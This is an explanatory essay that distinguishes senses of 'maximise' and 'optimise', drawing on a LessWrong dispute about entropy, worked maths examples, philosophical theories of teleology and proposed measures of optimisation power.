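# Optimising a quantity and merely tending to increase it: a distinction in arguments about maximising

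## What are the different meanings of "maximise"?

Strictly, to maximise a quantity is to make it as large as circumstances allow. People use the verb far more loosely. They write that firms maximise profit, natural selection maximises fitness, a gas maximises its entropy and a game-playing program maximises its score. In some of these cases somebody wants the quantity to be large and works to increase it, while in others it just tends to increase as the system runs.

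This loose usage matters because people draw conclusions from it. If a firm wants profit, its rivals can expect it to look for new customers when a tariff closes its best market. They couldn't predict anything similar just from knowing that some number had gone up every year.

### A quarrel about entropy

One of the bluntest statements of the difference comes from a dispute in the comments on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The dispute began under *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), who writes about the dangers of AI. The essay argues that people value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and that a powerful optimiser need not. Its example is an "expected paperclip maximiser", an imagined machine that ranks possible futures by the number of paperclips in them. Such a machine would look for better methods for as long as the search was worthwhile,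 and then use the best one repeatedly.

Tim Tyler, a commenter, disagreed. Anything that explores a large and mostly unknown range of options efficiently will avoid trying the same spot repeatedly, he argued, so boredom is useful for almost any goal. In an update dated 27 July 2011 he added that our civilisation maximises entropy, not paperclips, and that this hardly seemed much more interesting. (Entropy is a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's observable state.)

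Another commenter, Ghatanathoah, replied that civilisation does not act to maximise entropy, because people try to have fun and entropy rises as a side effect. Ghatanathoah compared the claim to saying that cows act to maximise the methane in the atmosphere. Later in the thread, Ghatanathoah said that Tyler was confusing two meanings of "maximise": "Is purposefully designed to greatly increase something by intelligent beings" and "Has a statistical tendency to greatly increase something". In Ghatanathoah's view, Tyler had evidence of the statistical tendency but was arguing as if he had evidence of purpose.

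Tyler answered that he meant neither. He wrote that maximising is not the same as increasing, and he had already made this point about evolution, which does not maximise methane production even though methane may be going up. He was referring to the maximum entropy production principle, a proposal that certain kinds of systems produce entropy as fast as their circumstances permit. This differs from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. The principle, if true, would pick out one course from many, whereas the second law permits both a slow leak and a burst pipe.

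Tyler also rejected the side-effect story. In his view, selection actively favours the destruction of energy sources, because organisms compete to reach them first and use them up before their rivals can. He thought it a mistake to picture civilisation as a collection of brains, since machines, corporations and stock markets maximise things too. He also denied having made the argument that Ghatanathoah attributed to him. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had never written of "purposeful" maximisation, and he said his own lesson was only that a process with a simple target can produce vast complexity.

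Tyler is right about the word. A choice between purpose and statistical tendency leaves no room for the claim he was making, which is stronger than a tendency and requires nobody's purposes. But this doesn't rescue the comparison with paperclips. The paperclip machine would switch methods if another method made more paperclips. Suppose that forests and economies really do produce entropy as fast as they can. It would still be open whether anything in them would switch methods for the sake of entropy. Competition for energy is Tyler's best evidence that something would, and it is weaker than it looks, because an organism that could lock the energy away from its rivals without using it up would have beaten them just as well. Another reply in the thread noted that living things do stockpile, acorns being one case. (Tyler's response was that they also eat their stockpiles.)

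Ghatanathoah's own alternative has a similar flaw. Ghatanathoah argued that civilisation tries to maximise fun because it consists of humans, and humans try to do what they enjoy. But a thousand people may each seek their own enjoyment without the group seeking anything, and the group may end up with much less enjoyment than it could have had. Ghatanathoah partly conceded this, granting that some people pursue their own fun at the expense of others'.

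### What a maximum is

Tyler's distinction between increase and maximum has an exact form in mathematics. An optimisation problem has an objective function *f*, whose value *f*(*x*) ranks each outcome *x*, and usually has constraints, which limit the set *S* of available outcomes. An outcome *x\** in *S* is a global maximum if *f*(*x\**) ≥ *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*. It is a local maximum if the inequality holds for every *x* in *S* that is close to *x\**.

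Suppose a farmer has 40 metres of fence and wants a rectangular pen with the largest possible area. If one side is *x* metres long, the other is 20 − *x*, and the area is *x*(20 − *x*). The best pen is a square, 10 metres by 10, with an area of 100 square metres. If a road and a ditch limit one side to at most 6 metres, the best pen is 6 by 14, with an area of 84 square metres. The area would still grow if that side could be longer, but 84 is a constrained maximum, the highest value that the stated constraints allow. The claim that a system is at a maximum is therefore incomplete until someone names the objective function and lists the constraints.

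"Maximising entropy" sometimes means maximising the rate of production now and sometimes the total over a long future, and a policy that is best for one can be poor for the other. In *God's Utility Function*, Tyler says that the physical mechanism behind the principle takes no account of the future, while organisms save fat and other reserves for later. In the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*, he also argued that blowing up a sun would be a bad way to maximise entropy in the long run if it destroyed living systems, because they would go on to cause more devastation than the explosion.

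The constraints are no easier to specify. Tyler wrote that ecosystems leave no usable energy behind "to the best of their ability". A critic in the thread replied that grazing animals keep much of the world's grassland and fertile ocean from photosynthesising at any given time, which lowers entropy production in the short run. The critic added that one can always attribute this to the limits of the ecosystem's ability, but then "ability" has to cover poorly defended plants, selfish genes and much else. Tyler answered that grazers also open up new ways of using energy, and that the planet would probably dissipate less energy without them. Even if that is true, it shows only that grazers increase dissipation, not that any ecosystem maximises it.

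### Five claims

Ghatanathoah gives two meanings of "maximise", and Tyler's correction adds a third. Ghatanathoah's phrase "purposefully designed" combines two separate ideas, which makes four. Neither commenter distinguished a fifth meaning, that a quantity went up, which does not by itself amount to a tendency. Someone who says that a system maximises a quantity may be making any of these five claims.

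1. The quantity rose. This is a report about the past, and two measurements settle it.
2. The quantity has a tendency to increase. It rises from most starting states, whatever the reason.
3. The quantity is at a constrained maximum.
4. The system is directed at raising the quantity. It would change what it does if a different course were needed to raise it.
5. The system was designed for raising the quantity. Someone built it or chose it in order to raise that quantity.

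The meanings of "maximise" cannot be ranked so that each one implies those below it. Water in a bath that is full to the overflow pipe is at a constrained maximum, but it has stopped rising. A salesman's efforts can be directed at raising sales, as he tries one pitch after another, even in a year when sales only fall.

Being directed at an end and being designed for it are the easiest meanings to confuse, because many familiar machines are both. A brewery might build a ramp so that more barrels reach the cellar each hour. The ramp is designed to raise that number but is not directed at raising it, because it doesn't adjust when conditions change. If a barrel jams halfway down, the ramp stays as it was, and if the cellar door is moved to the other side of the yard, the ramp still leads to the old spot. The brewer and the ramp together do form a system directed at moving barrels.

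A wild tree is the opposite case, because nobody designed it but it changes what it does when getting light requires a different course. If a screen blocks its sunny side, new growth will bend towards the light that remains. Ghatanathoah would have called it a metaphor to say that the tree maximises light, since in Ghatanathoah's view only minds that forecast the future literally have goals or maximise anything. Whether a system is "directed" depends instead on how it would behave if circumstances were different, whether or not it forecasts anything.

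It matters which quantity one names. According to Tyler's essay, trees grow tall to reach the sun's energy first and so degrade it faster. In an ordinary forest, trees that catch more light also degrade more energy, so observing the forest cannot show which of the two their growth is directed at. But bare dark ground also turns sunlight into heat, and a shaded seedling beside such ground still grows towards light for its own leaves. The evidence that growth is directed is therefore evidence about catching light, and it does not extend to every other quantity that rises when trees catch more of it.

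### A town with more traffic every year

Suppose a counter on a town's only bridge recorded 10,000 vehicles a day ten years ago and records 14,000 now. The counts show that traffic rose by 40 per cent, but they don't prove a resident's complaint that the town "maximises traffic".

An increase in traffic doesn't establish that traffic *tends* to rise, since the whole increase might come from one warehouse that opened in the sixth year. The evidence for a tendency would be stronger if traffic had climbed back after a flood closed the bridge for a winter, or if it had followed the same pattern from different starting points in similar towns with growing populations and cheap parking. Traffic can tend to rise without anyone wanting more cars on the road, because people move in, buy cars and drive to work.

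To find out whether the bridge is at a constrained maximum, one needs to know what it could carry. A simple model from traffic engineering has speed falling in a straight line as cars crowd together. Let cars travel at 60 kilometres an hour on an empty bridge and come to a standstill at 120 cars per kilometre of lane. With *k* cars per kilometre, the number that cross in an hour is the density times the speed:

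flow = *k* × 60 × (1 − *k*/120)

The flow is greatest at *k* = 60, when cars move at 30 kilometres an hour and 1,800 cross each hour in each lane. At *k* = 90 they move at 15 kilometres an hour, and only 1,350 cross. So in the worst of the rush hour, adding cars to the bridge lowers the number that get across. With one lane each way, the bridge could carry at most 2 × 1,800 × 24 = 86,400 vehicles a day. Daily traffic has risen for ten years but is still only 14,000, about a sixth of that maximum. For some minutes each morning, though, the flow may be at its maximum, or *k* may already be above 60.

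"Maximise" can mean reaching a local maximum or a global one. Suppose the council adjusts the cycle of the traffic lights at the end of the bridge a few seconds at a time and stops at 60 seconds, because 55 and 65 both let fewer cars through. Sixty seconds is a local maximum, but a cycle of 100 seconds might let even more cars through, and the council would never have found it by making small adjustments.

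One way to test whether the town is directed at raising its traffic is to imagine a change that would lower the count and ask whether anything would counteract it. If a fast railway opens and a third of the drivers take the train, the count drops and the drivers do nothing to restore it, because they were directed at getting to work. If a company ran the bridge, cut its toll whenever the count dipped, and advertised when a lower toll was not enough, that system would be directed at raising traffic, even though the ten years of counts could be identical without the company. It might instead be directed at raising revenue, with traffic as a stand-in. We could tell which by seeing whether the company would choose a toll increase that brought in more money from fewer cars.

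Whether the bridge was designed to raise traffic depends on why the council built it fifty years ago. If the council wanted to bring shoppers in by car, it designed the bridge to raise traffic, even if no shoppers ever came. But if it built the bridge so that ambulances could reach the hospital, raising traffic was not part of the design, however busy the bridge has since become.

### Four steps that do not follow

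Most bad arguments about maximising start from one of the weaker claims, for which there is evidence, and conclude that a stronger one is true. They commonly do this in four ways.

A quantity can tend to increase without being at a maximum. For example, the number of crossings on a bridge can rise for a decade and still be only a sixth of the bridge's capacity. A defender can reply that the number is at its maximum given everyone's jobs, habits and dislike of queues. But with enough constraints of that sort, the only possible outcome is the one that happened, so every number counts as a maximum, including last year's lower one.

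A quantity can rise reliably in ordinary conditions whether a process is directed at increasing it or merely tends to increase it. We can tell the two apart only when something blocks the usual course. Still, the more reliably the quantity rises, the more tempting it is to infer directedness from a tendency.

It is a mistake to infer that something is valuable because a system is directed at it. The toll company is directed at filling the bridge with cars, but it doesn't follow that the town should want them. Ghatanathoah pressed this objection hardest, on moral grounds, and Tyler replied that he was describing how systems behave, not making moral claims.

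Tyler argues from "it maximises entropy" to "so it does not maximise anything else". The biologist Richard Dawkins had asked what quantity living things look built to maximise, and had answered that it was the survival of DNA. Tyler's answer is entropy production. When a system seems to maximise two quantities, he argues, the expected utility theorem allows us to look for a single true one. He prefers entropy production because it explains roughly the same things as DNA survival and a good deal more. On his view, genetics is then an implementation detail.

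The theorem doesn't support this. It shows that an agent whose preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some function. That function can count several things at once, and the theorem gives no way to decide which of two descriptions of a forest is true.

One outcome can also be best by two measures. Of all the rectangular pens that 40 metres of fence can enclose, the square has the largest area. It also has the shortest diagonal, because the square of the diagonal equals 400 minus twice the area. A farmer who wants the most grass and a farmer who wants a lamp in the middle to be as close as possible to the corners will therefore build the same pen. No theorem makes either measure the true objective, and measuring the pen would not show which farmer had built it.

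A change of circumstances could reveal the difference between the two farmers. If a straight river serves as one side, the fence has to cover only three. The farmer who wants grass now runs the fence 10 metres out from the bank, 20 metres along and 10 metres back, which encloses 200 square metres. The farmer with the lamp runs it 16 metres out, 8 along and 16 back, which encloses only 128 square metres.

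## How have philosophers separated aiming at an end from merely reaching it?

The two farmers changed their plans in different ways when the river changed the problem, which showed what each was aiming at. But by this test of changed circumstances, a marble in a bowl also seems to be aiming at the bottom, though almost nobody believes it is. It rolls there from wherever you release it, and if you flick it up the side, it returns by a new path.

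Teleology means explaining a thing or process by the end it serves. Much of the philosophical work on it since the 1940s has tried to say what the marble lacks. Three other cases help compare the answers. A thermostat turns the furnace on when a room drops below 19 degrees and off when it passes 21. A young tree grows towards the light. A woman saves £200 a month towards a £12,000 deposit on a flat, and when her rent goes up she cancels a holiday to keep saving.

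Aristotle would have said that the marble has an end in going down, because he held that earth, air, fire and water each move towards a natural place unless something stops them. An acorn likewise has an end in becoming an oak, and neither end requires anyone's intention. *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes him as resisting atomists such as Democritus, who thought everything came about through the blind necessity of matter, and as insisting that ends are real even though things often fall short of them. Unlike the tree, the saver deliberates. The thermostat is the exception, because an artefact gets its end from the people who make or use it. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) calls this extrinsic purpose and contrasts it with the intrinsic purpose of living things, which direct themselves towards their own growth and survival.

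Spinoza complained that the doctrine of final causes treats an effect as a cause (quoted in Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023, *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*). If a tree grows in order to reach the light, something that hasn't happened yet seems to shape what the tree does today. As Hennig (2011) points out in *Teleonomy*, Aristotle never claimed that the future acts on the present, but the suspicion that final causes require this persisted.

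### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, removed the puzzle by replacing the future end with a present error. Their essay became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. A target-seeking torpedo picks up signals from the ship and uses them to reduce any turn that would carry it too far. In this process, called negative feedback, the gap between the system's present state and its goal controls what the system does next. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way.

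They also distinguished being designed for a purpose from being directed at a goal. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's movement isn't directed at any final condition. Someone can fire a gun for a purpose or at random, whereas pursuing a goal is part of how the torpedo runs. Feedback explains how something can miss its goal while still being directed at it. A machine that overcorrects will swing further and further to each side. They compared this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

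Their scheme excludes the marble at an early step. They call behaviour active when the object supplies the energy, and only active behaviour can be purposeful, but the marble's energy came from somebody's hand. The thermostat and its furnace qualify. The tree probably does too, because it burns its own sugars to grow, and its bending towards light is a tropism. They count the tropisms of single-celled organisms as feedback without prediction. The saver belongs with their cat, which runs to where the mouse will be. But the energy rule excludes the marble for the wrong reason. They class a soaring bird's behaviour as passive because its energy comes from the air, so a vulture gliding down to a carcass would have no purpose while it glided.

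Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked nearly every definition in the essay. The essay defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, so a stationary stone would be behaving whenever traffic passed it. More seriously, he doubted that anyone could identify an inanimate object's goal without implicitly relying on a human purpose. If a torpedo loses the ship and hits a rock, it has still reached a definite final relation to the rock, and perhaps we call that a miss only because we know what the crew wanted. He argued that purpose requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, though the agent need not be conscious of either.

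In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with the example of a car that follows a man down a road to run him over. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors steered the car instead of a driver. It would make little difference to the man, who has to decide which way to jump. A similar reply applies to the torpedo. Before it hit the rock, it was turning towards the ship, and it would have turned again if the ship had, whatever the crew wanted.

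The saver is harder to explain in terms of feedback. If the developer has secretly gone bankrupt and the block of flats will never exist, no signal can come back from it, yet she is still saving for it. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem in 1959 with the example of a cat waiting at an empty mousehole. An account based on beliefs and desires handles such cases easily, but anyone who requires beliefs and desires has to deny that the thermostat and the tree aim at anything.

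### Nagel's conditions and the marble

R. B. Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel kept the idea of correction but did not require signals. They looked for a pattern in behaviour, whatever mechanism produced it. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever would otherwise keep it from the goal. Nagel's standard example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that depend on how much the blood contains.

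The thermostat, the tree and the saver all show persistence and plasticity. So does the marble, as Bedau complains in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, and so does a pendulum that returns to rest after each gust of wind. Nagel conceded that without some further condition, nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

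Nagel, following Sommerhoff, added the condition that the variables controlling the process must be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Suppes (1980), in a *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, thought this a reasonable requirement, and it does distinguish some cases. When a 5-gram marble sits 1 centimetre from the centre of a spherical bowl of radius 10 centimetres, gravity pushes it back along the slope with a force of about 0.005 newtons. At 2 centimetres the force is about 0.01 newtons. The bowl's shape and the marble's weight fix the force at each position, so the two variables are not independent. In a room at 15 degrees, by contrast, the furnace may be on, or it may be off because a wire has come loose. The laws of nature permit both, because the furnace responds to the cold only through its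 wiring.

Whether the condition works depends on which variables must be independent, and Bedau considers the possibilities. If any two will do, a pendulum meets the condition when its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature, because temperature and gravity are independent. But this pendulum is no more purposeful than an ordinary one. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet still qualifies. If those forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the blood example, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. If the restoring force must be independent of the disturbance, the condition excludes almost every genuine case, because a working regulator matches the force to the disturbance.

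Nagel's final version allows the match so long as the system itself brings it about. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If the governor is unhooked, any spread of the arms can go with any engine speed. Bedau answers that if a bowl is smashed, nothing matches the marble's displacement either. He also doesn't think that making a system more complex would give it a goal. He describes a pendulum that still has no goal, even though it hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, a waterfall powers the magnet beneath it, and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the length of the band.

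The smashed bowl is the weakest of these examples. An unhooked governor's arms can still hang at any angle, but smashing the bowl removes the push back to the centre and leaves no part whose state could vary independently of the marble's position. So Nagel's condition does exclude the marble if it is read as requiring that some part of the system have states of its own, tied to the disturbance only by the way the system is put together. The Golden Gate pendulum also fails on this reading, since the traffic doesn't depend on where the bob has swung. If someone wired the magnet to pull harder as the bob strayed further, it would no longer be silly to say that the apparatus was holding the bob in place.

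Even on this reading, Nagel's condition can exclude the ball in the bowl but still counts some other natural regulators as goal-directed. In warm climates rain dissolves silicate rock faster, which over hundreds of thousands of years draws carbon dioxide out of the air and cools the planet. The rate of weathering can vary independently of temperature, since it also depends on how much rock is exposed, and its link to temperature depends on a particular arrangement of rocks, rain and sea. The process is therefore plastic and persistent, yet no one supposes that the rocks are aiming at a climate.

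### Turtles and programs

In the 1950s, some biologists would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay its eggs, because they feared endorsing final causes. Colin Pittendrigh thought this caution unnecessary. In 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" to describe systems as end-directed without implying that ends are causes. As Hennig reads him, Pittendrigh wanted to separate describing something as directed at an end from explaining why it is so directed.

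That advice is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the marble aims at the bottom. Hennig observes that ordinary descriptions of events already mention how they will end. Something that is falling over has not yet fallen, and we identify what is happening by the state it will end in. "Rolling to the bottom" is a description of this kind. If teleonomy is only a way of describing things, all four cases have it.

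In 1974 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave the word *teleonomic* a different meaning. MacNeill (2006) sets out Mayr's division of processes in *Teleological and Teleonomic*. A *teleomatic* process reaches its end state through natural law alone, like a falling rock or a red-hot iron bar that cools to room temperature. Mayr included processes governed by the second law of thermodynamics in this category. A *teleonomic* process owes its direction to a program, as when a fertilised egg grows into an adult or beavers build a dam. Mayr thought natural selection had wholly or partly produced these programs but had no goal itself, because it doesn't plan ahead.

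Mayr's distinction sorts the four cases as most people would want. The marble is teleomatic and the tree is teleonomic, because its genes carry the program. The thermostat can count as teleonomic too, since Mayr allowed for programmed machines, and the saver has a plan in her head. But people could see that trees grow towards light long before anyone knew about genes. Suppes agrees with Nagel that we attribute goals to behaviour without being able to inspect any program that controls it. Hennig adds that the genetic code is inside the organism but not inside processes such as bone growth, so by Mayr's own wording something external directs bone growth too. Different causes can also have the same effect, as when a natural heart and an artificial one have the same function for different reasons.

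Mayr's definition of a program also assumes what it is meant to explain. He defines a program as coded or prearranged information that leads a process towards a given end. Without the reference to an end, the punched paper roll in a player piano would be a program too, and it reliably brings the piano to the final chord. But if a key sticks, the piano plays on without the note, because the roll supplies instructions but doesn't correct errors.

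### Being there because of an effect

In the 1970s, the American philosopher Larry Wright shifted attention from how a thing behaves to why it exists. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Similarly, he held that behaviour is for the sake of a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and happens *because* it has that tendency.

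The marble fails this test. Its rolling tends to take it to the bottom, but it rolls because of the slope under it at each moment, regardless of where the slope eventually leads. The saver's deposits pass, since she would stop making them if they did not bring the flat any closer. The thermostat is on the wall because it keeps the room warm.

Philosophers who developed Wright's idea used evolution to explain the tree's growth. In a selected-effect account, a trait's function is whatever its earlier versions did that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors to survive, so only the pumping is a function. Similarly, the tree grows towards light because such growth fed earlier trees. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, had already argued that selection is a mechanistic process that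 accounts for end-directed structures, and that biology can't do without teleological explanation.

In 1976 Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula. A scientist notices a leak in a hose carrying poisonous gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and releasing gas is a result of the leak, yet the leak has no function. Requiring a history of selection rules out this example. But Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue that selection needs organisms to reproduce, which takes metabolic work already directed at that end. In their view, selection can explain why a plant has one kind of leaf and not another, but it presupposes some of the directedness it is supposed to explain.

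Wright's test is also closer to "designed for" than to "directed at", since even the brewery's ramp passes it. Selected effects provide a natural counterpart to design, so we can say what a leaf is for without supposing that anyone built it.

### Good for something

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its coming to rest benefits nobody, and no list of variables or causes will supply that benefit. To support this, he imagines cases where the marble's physics is the same but its behaviour is useful. An animal might have a marble-and-bowl organ that keeps it balanced, or people might set a bowl on a table to measure how steady the table is. In both cases the marble rolls exactly as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system, and he attributes the change to the benefit. Putting the bowl inside something large and complicated would not be enough, since a solar system can contain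 any number of simple equilibria and have no goals.

"Good for" means more here than "helps to continue". Water flowing into a draining bath keeps the whirlpool going, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, which has no interests. A plant, however, can be better or worse off. So the tree has a good of its own, the thermostat benefits the household, and the saver benefits herself. Bedau treats benefit only as a necessary condition, and in a note he weakens it to require only that someone believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value.

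Suppose the household moves out and leaves the heating on. The thermostat keeps the empty room at 20 degrees and runs the heating harder when a window blows open. Nobody benefits, but anyone who wanted the room cold would face the same opposition as before. Under the looser condition, Bedau can still call the thermostat goal-directed because somebody once intended a benefit. But then the difference between aiming at an end and merely reaching it is a fact about the people who installed the thermostat, and it has no bearing on what the thermostat will do next.

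### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea, by contrast, allow physical systems to count as goal-directed. On their theory, a thing is directed by a field, a larger structure that surrounds and steers it. A bacterium swimming towards food follows a gradient that extends far beyond its body, so the gradient can still guide it back if it strays. They illustrate how much freedom this leaves with a helium balloon drifting about a room. Each atom can move anywhere inside the balloon, but the balloon carries it around the room.

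They regard the possibility of failure as characteristic of goals. Most acorns are eaten by squirrels instead of becoming oaks, and a lion that always caught the gazelle would not need to try. But they deny that this conflicts with physical determinism, and they apply the theory to purely physical systems as well as to organisms. On this theory, gravity and the bowl give the marble a simple kind of direction. The tree's direction comes partly from the light around it. The saver is harder to explain, because nothing in the housing market draws her to the bank as sugar draws a bacterium. The structure that steers her has to be inside her, perhaps a lasting want that keeps bringing her other plans back into line.

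*Teleology* (Hulswit, 1996) shows that the American logician Charles Peirce had reached a related position by 1902. For Peirce, a process tends to an end if, within limits, the same result still comes about by an independent route when one mechanical route is blocked. He applied this to gases, which spread evenly through their containers from any starting arrangement. He thought that only a statistical law could explain this, not a list of separate collisions. Because "teleological" might be too strong, he suggested "finious" for processes that approach a final state and never run backwards.

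Peirce is right that the gas will get past many obstacles. It does so because nearly all the arrangements open to its molecules are spread out, so almost any route leads to one. But an airtight partition across the container would keep the gas on one side, and nothing in the gas would act to get past it.

### Stirring the coffee

Deacon and García-Valdecasas agree that all causal dispositions depend on outside influences, but they think field theory misses what is special about organisms. They contrast terminal processes with target-directed ones. A terminal process runs by itself until some variable reaches a maximum or minimum. Examples are a thrown ball coming to rest on the ground, two magnets meeting, and frozen food warming to the temperature of the kitchen. A target-directed process does work to reach a state the system would not settle into if left alone, and conditions inside the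 system determine that state.

The second law of thermodynamics describes a terminal process, in which a system of many interacting parts gains entropy until it reaches equilibrium, where its entropy is as high as the boundary conditions allow. The system moves in this direction because of an asymmetry in the changes that are possible, without any work pulling it towards equilibrium. But equilibrium has no satisfaction conditions, which means that the system can't succeed or fail at reaching it. If someone drinks a cup of tea before the sugar has spread, the sugar hasn't failed at anything. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, makes the same point about chemistry, arguing that no reaction outside life is correct or incorrect, whereas an injured organ can malfunction.

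Purposeful work can lower entropy locally, as a refrigerator does in its own compartment, but it can also make entropy rise faster. Stirring sugar into coffee, their example, does this, and so do clearing brush from a stream and chewing food. They argue that these acts are still purposeful because somebody does work to change what would otherwise have happened (here, how quickly it happened) and does it for someone's benefit.

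The example is slightly awkward for them, because they also say that a target is a state that things would not have settled into anyway, and the coffee would eventually have become evenly sweet without stirring. Describing the target more fully solves the problem. The drinker wants coffee that is sweet and still hot, and a cup left alone will be cold long before it is evenly sweet. She is not trying to increase entropy. If her coffee is already sweet enough, she won't stir in more sugar, even though doing so would raise the entropy further.

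A climber heading for a summit can go no higher once she reaches it, but she is as purposeful as the saver, who stops at £12,000. A process must therefore be terminal because it reaches its end without anything working to bring that end about, not because the end is a maximum or some other extreme.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas count even whirlpools and convection cells as terminal. These may dissipate energy as fast as their medium permits, which is the behaviour Tyler saw in living systems, but this depletes the difference in temperature or pressure that sustains them. To show how a target could arise from such processes, Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe a hypothetical molecular system, the "autogenic virus", in which two catalysts each speed up the formation of the other. Alone, this reaction would run until the raw materials ran short or the catalysts drifted apart. But it also produces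 molecules that self-assemble into a shell. The shell grows best where the reaction is fastest, so it tends to close around the catalysts before they have used up the raw materials. If the shell breaks where fresh materials are available, the reaction and the shell assembly start again and continue until a shell has closed.

A shell that closes again after damage looks a lot like a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a flick. They answer that somebody has to supply the marble's bowl, whereas each half of the autogenic virus makes the conditions that the other half needs. This is a real difference, and trees plainly have the same mutual dependence between their parts on a much larger scale. A thermostat lacks it, because although it holds a room at a temperature where the room would not settle by itself, the household supplies its set point and furnace and is the one that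 benefits.

### Kind or degree?

Mayr called the line between programmed and unprogrammed processes clear-cut. Bedau calls the difference qualitative, arguing that no number of extra variables will turn a pendulum into a woodpecker hunting for grubs. García-Valdecasas describes a "radical phase transition" between systems that merely organise themselves and systems that act for their own benefit. Wright's test also makes the difference one of kind, since a thing is either there because of an effect or not. Peirce, however, rejected any sharp division between mechanical and purposive processes, and Babcock and McShea's theory leaves only a difference of degree between the marble and the tree. Rosenblueth and colleagues sorted behaviour with a series of yes-or-no questions, but admitted that the choice of feature in each question was arbitrary.

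Persistence and plasticity come in degrees. A marble will roll round a pebble, but a dent halfway down the side can trap it. The thermostat can keep the room warm with a window open in January, but not with a candle under its sensor. The tree will grow round a screen, but in a dark shed it will stretch and die. The saver can change banks, move somewhere cheaper or take a second job. Formal measures of optimisation are attempts to quantify such differences.

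Whether a system can fail is a separate question from how many obstacles it would overcome. We say that the candle fools the thermostat, but we would never say that the dent fools the marble. The thermostat's extra machinery can't be the whole reason, because the weathering rocks have comparable machinery. If a hot spring under the rocks sped up the weathering in a climate that was already too cold, no one would say that the rocks had made a mistake. The thermostat has a job that it can get wrong because of why it is on the wall and whom it keeps warm, as Wright and Bedau would each say in their own way. An opponent of a system needs to know how many obstacles it would overcome, which is a question of degree. Whether falling short would count as failure looks much more like a question of kind, and we can't settle it by watching the system overcome obstacles.

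## What tests tell an optimiser from a process that only drifts?

The simplest way to measure how well a system has done is to count how many outcomes would have been at least as good. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this count into a formula. You rank the possible outcomes by whatever the system is supposed to be aiming at, then find what share of them rank at least as high as the one that happened:

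optimisation power = −log₂ (number ranked at least as high ÷ number of possible outcomes)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means hitting a target half the size.

Ten gas molecules in a box can each be in the left half or the right, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements. A machine with a tiny door has to get eight particular molecules into the left half, while the other two can be in either half. Only four arrangements meet this goal, so the machine scores −log₂(4/1,024) = 8 bits if it succeeds.

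Without the machine, the molecules wander, and their arrangements can be ranked by entropy, which is higher the more evenly the molecules divide. An eight-two split scores only 0.03 bits, because 1,002 of the 1,024 arrangements are at least that even. A perfect five-five split scores 2 bits, but about a quarter of all arrangements are five-five, so the gas will often reach one by chance. A litre of air has more than 10²² molecules, and in almost all of its arrangements they are spread too evenly for any instrument to detect a difference. If the ranking counts those arrangements as ties, reaching thermal equilibrium scores practically nothing.

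The machine raises entropy as well. Yudkowsky gives the example of forcing a switch into the position you want when you don't know its current position. To do this, you have to shed at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. Optimising anything therefore raises entropy, even though you care only about the result you want, such as the switch's position, and aren't ranking outcomes by entropy.

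A high score doesn't prove that anything was optimising. One commenter on the essay gave the example of a 10-bit outcome, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. If every optimiser that might have been present would have scored at least 100 bits, the 10-bit outcome is evidence that none of them was there. Another commenter objected that the formula leaves out the number of trials. A machine that stumbles on the right arrangement after a million attempts gets the same 8 bits as one that goes straight to it.

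Besides measuring optimisation in bits, Yudkowsky adds the condition that talk of optimisation is useful when you can predict where a system will end up but not how it will get there. A coin that lands heads 30 times running scores 30 bits if you rank the outcomes by the number of heads, but there is no need to suppose that the coin wants to land heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much and assumes less.

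### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, argued against a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or doing something random. A cap screwed onto a bottle of water easily meets these definitions, since the water would evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is only a rigid object. Like the brewery's ramp, it was designed for an end, in this case keeping water in, but is not directed at it.

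Filan admits that the cap is a weak counterexample to Yudkowsky, because "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "optimiser". His liver is a better counterexample because it is too complicated to have a short mechanical description. This kind of definition still counts it as optimising his bank balance, since he would die and earn nothing without it, and it's hard to think of anything it could do that would leave him much richer as long as the rest of his body works as it does.

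The test of changed circumstances gives a better answer. If someone offered Filan a fortune to stay drunk for a week, his liver would still clear the alcohol from his blood. His liver happens to help him earn money, but it would not behave differently if earning money required it to.

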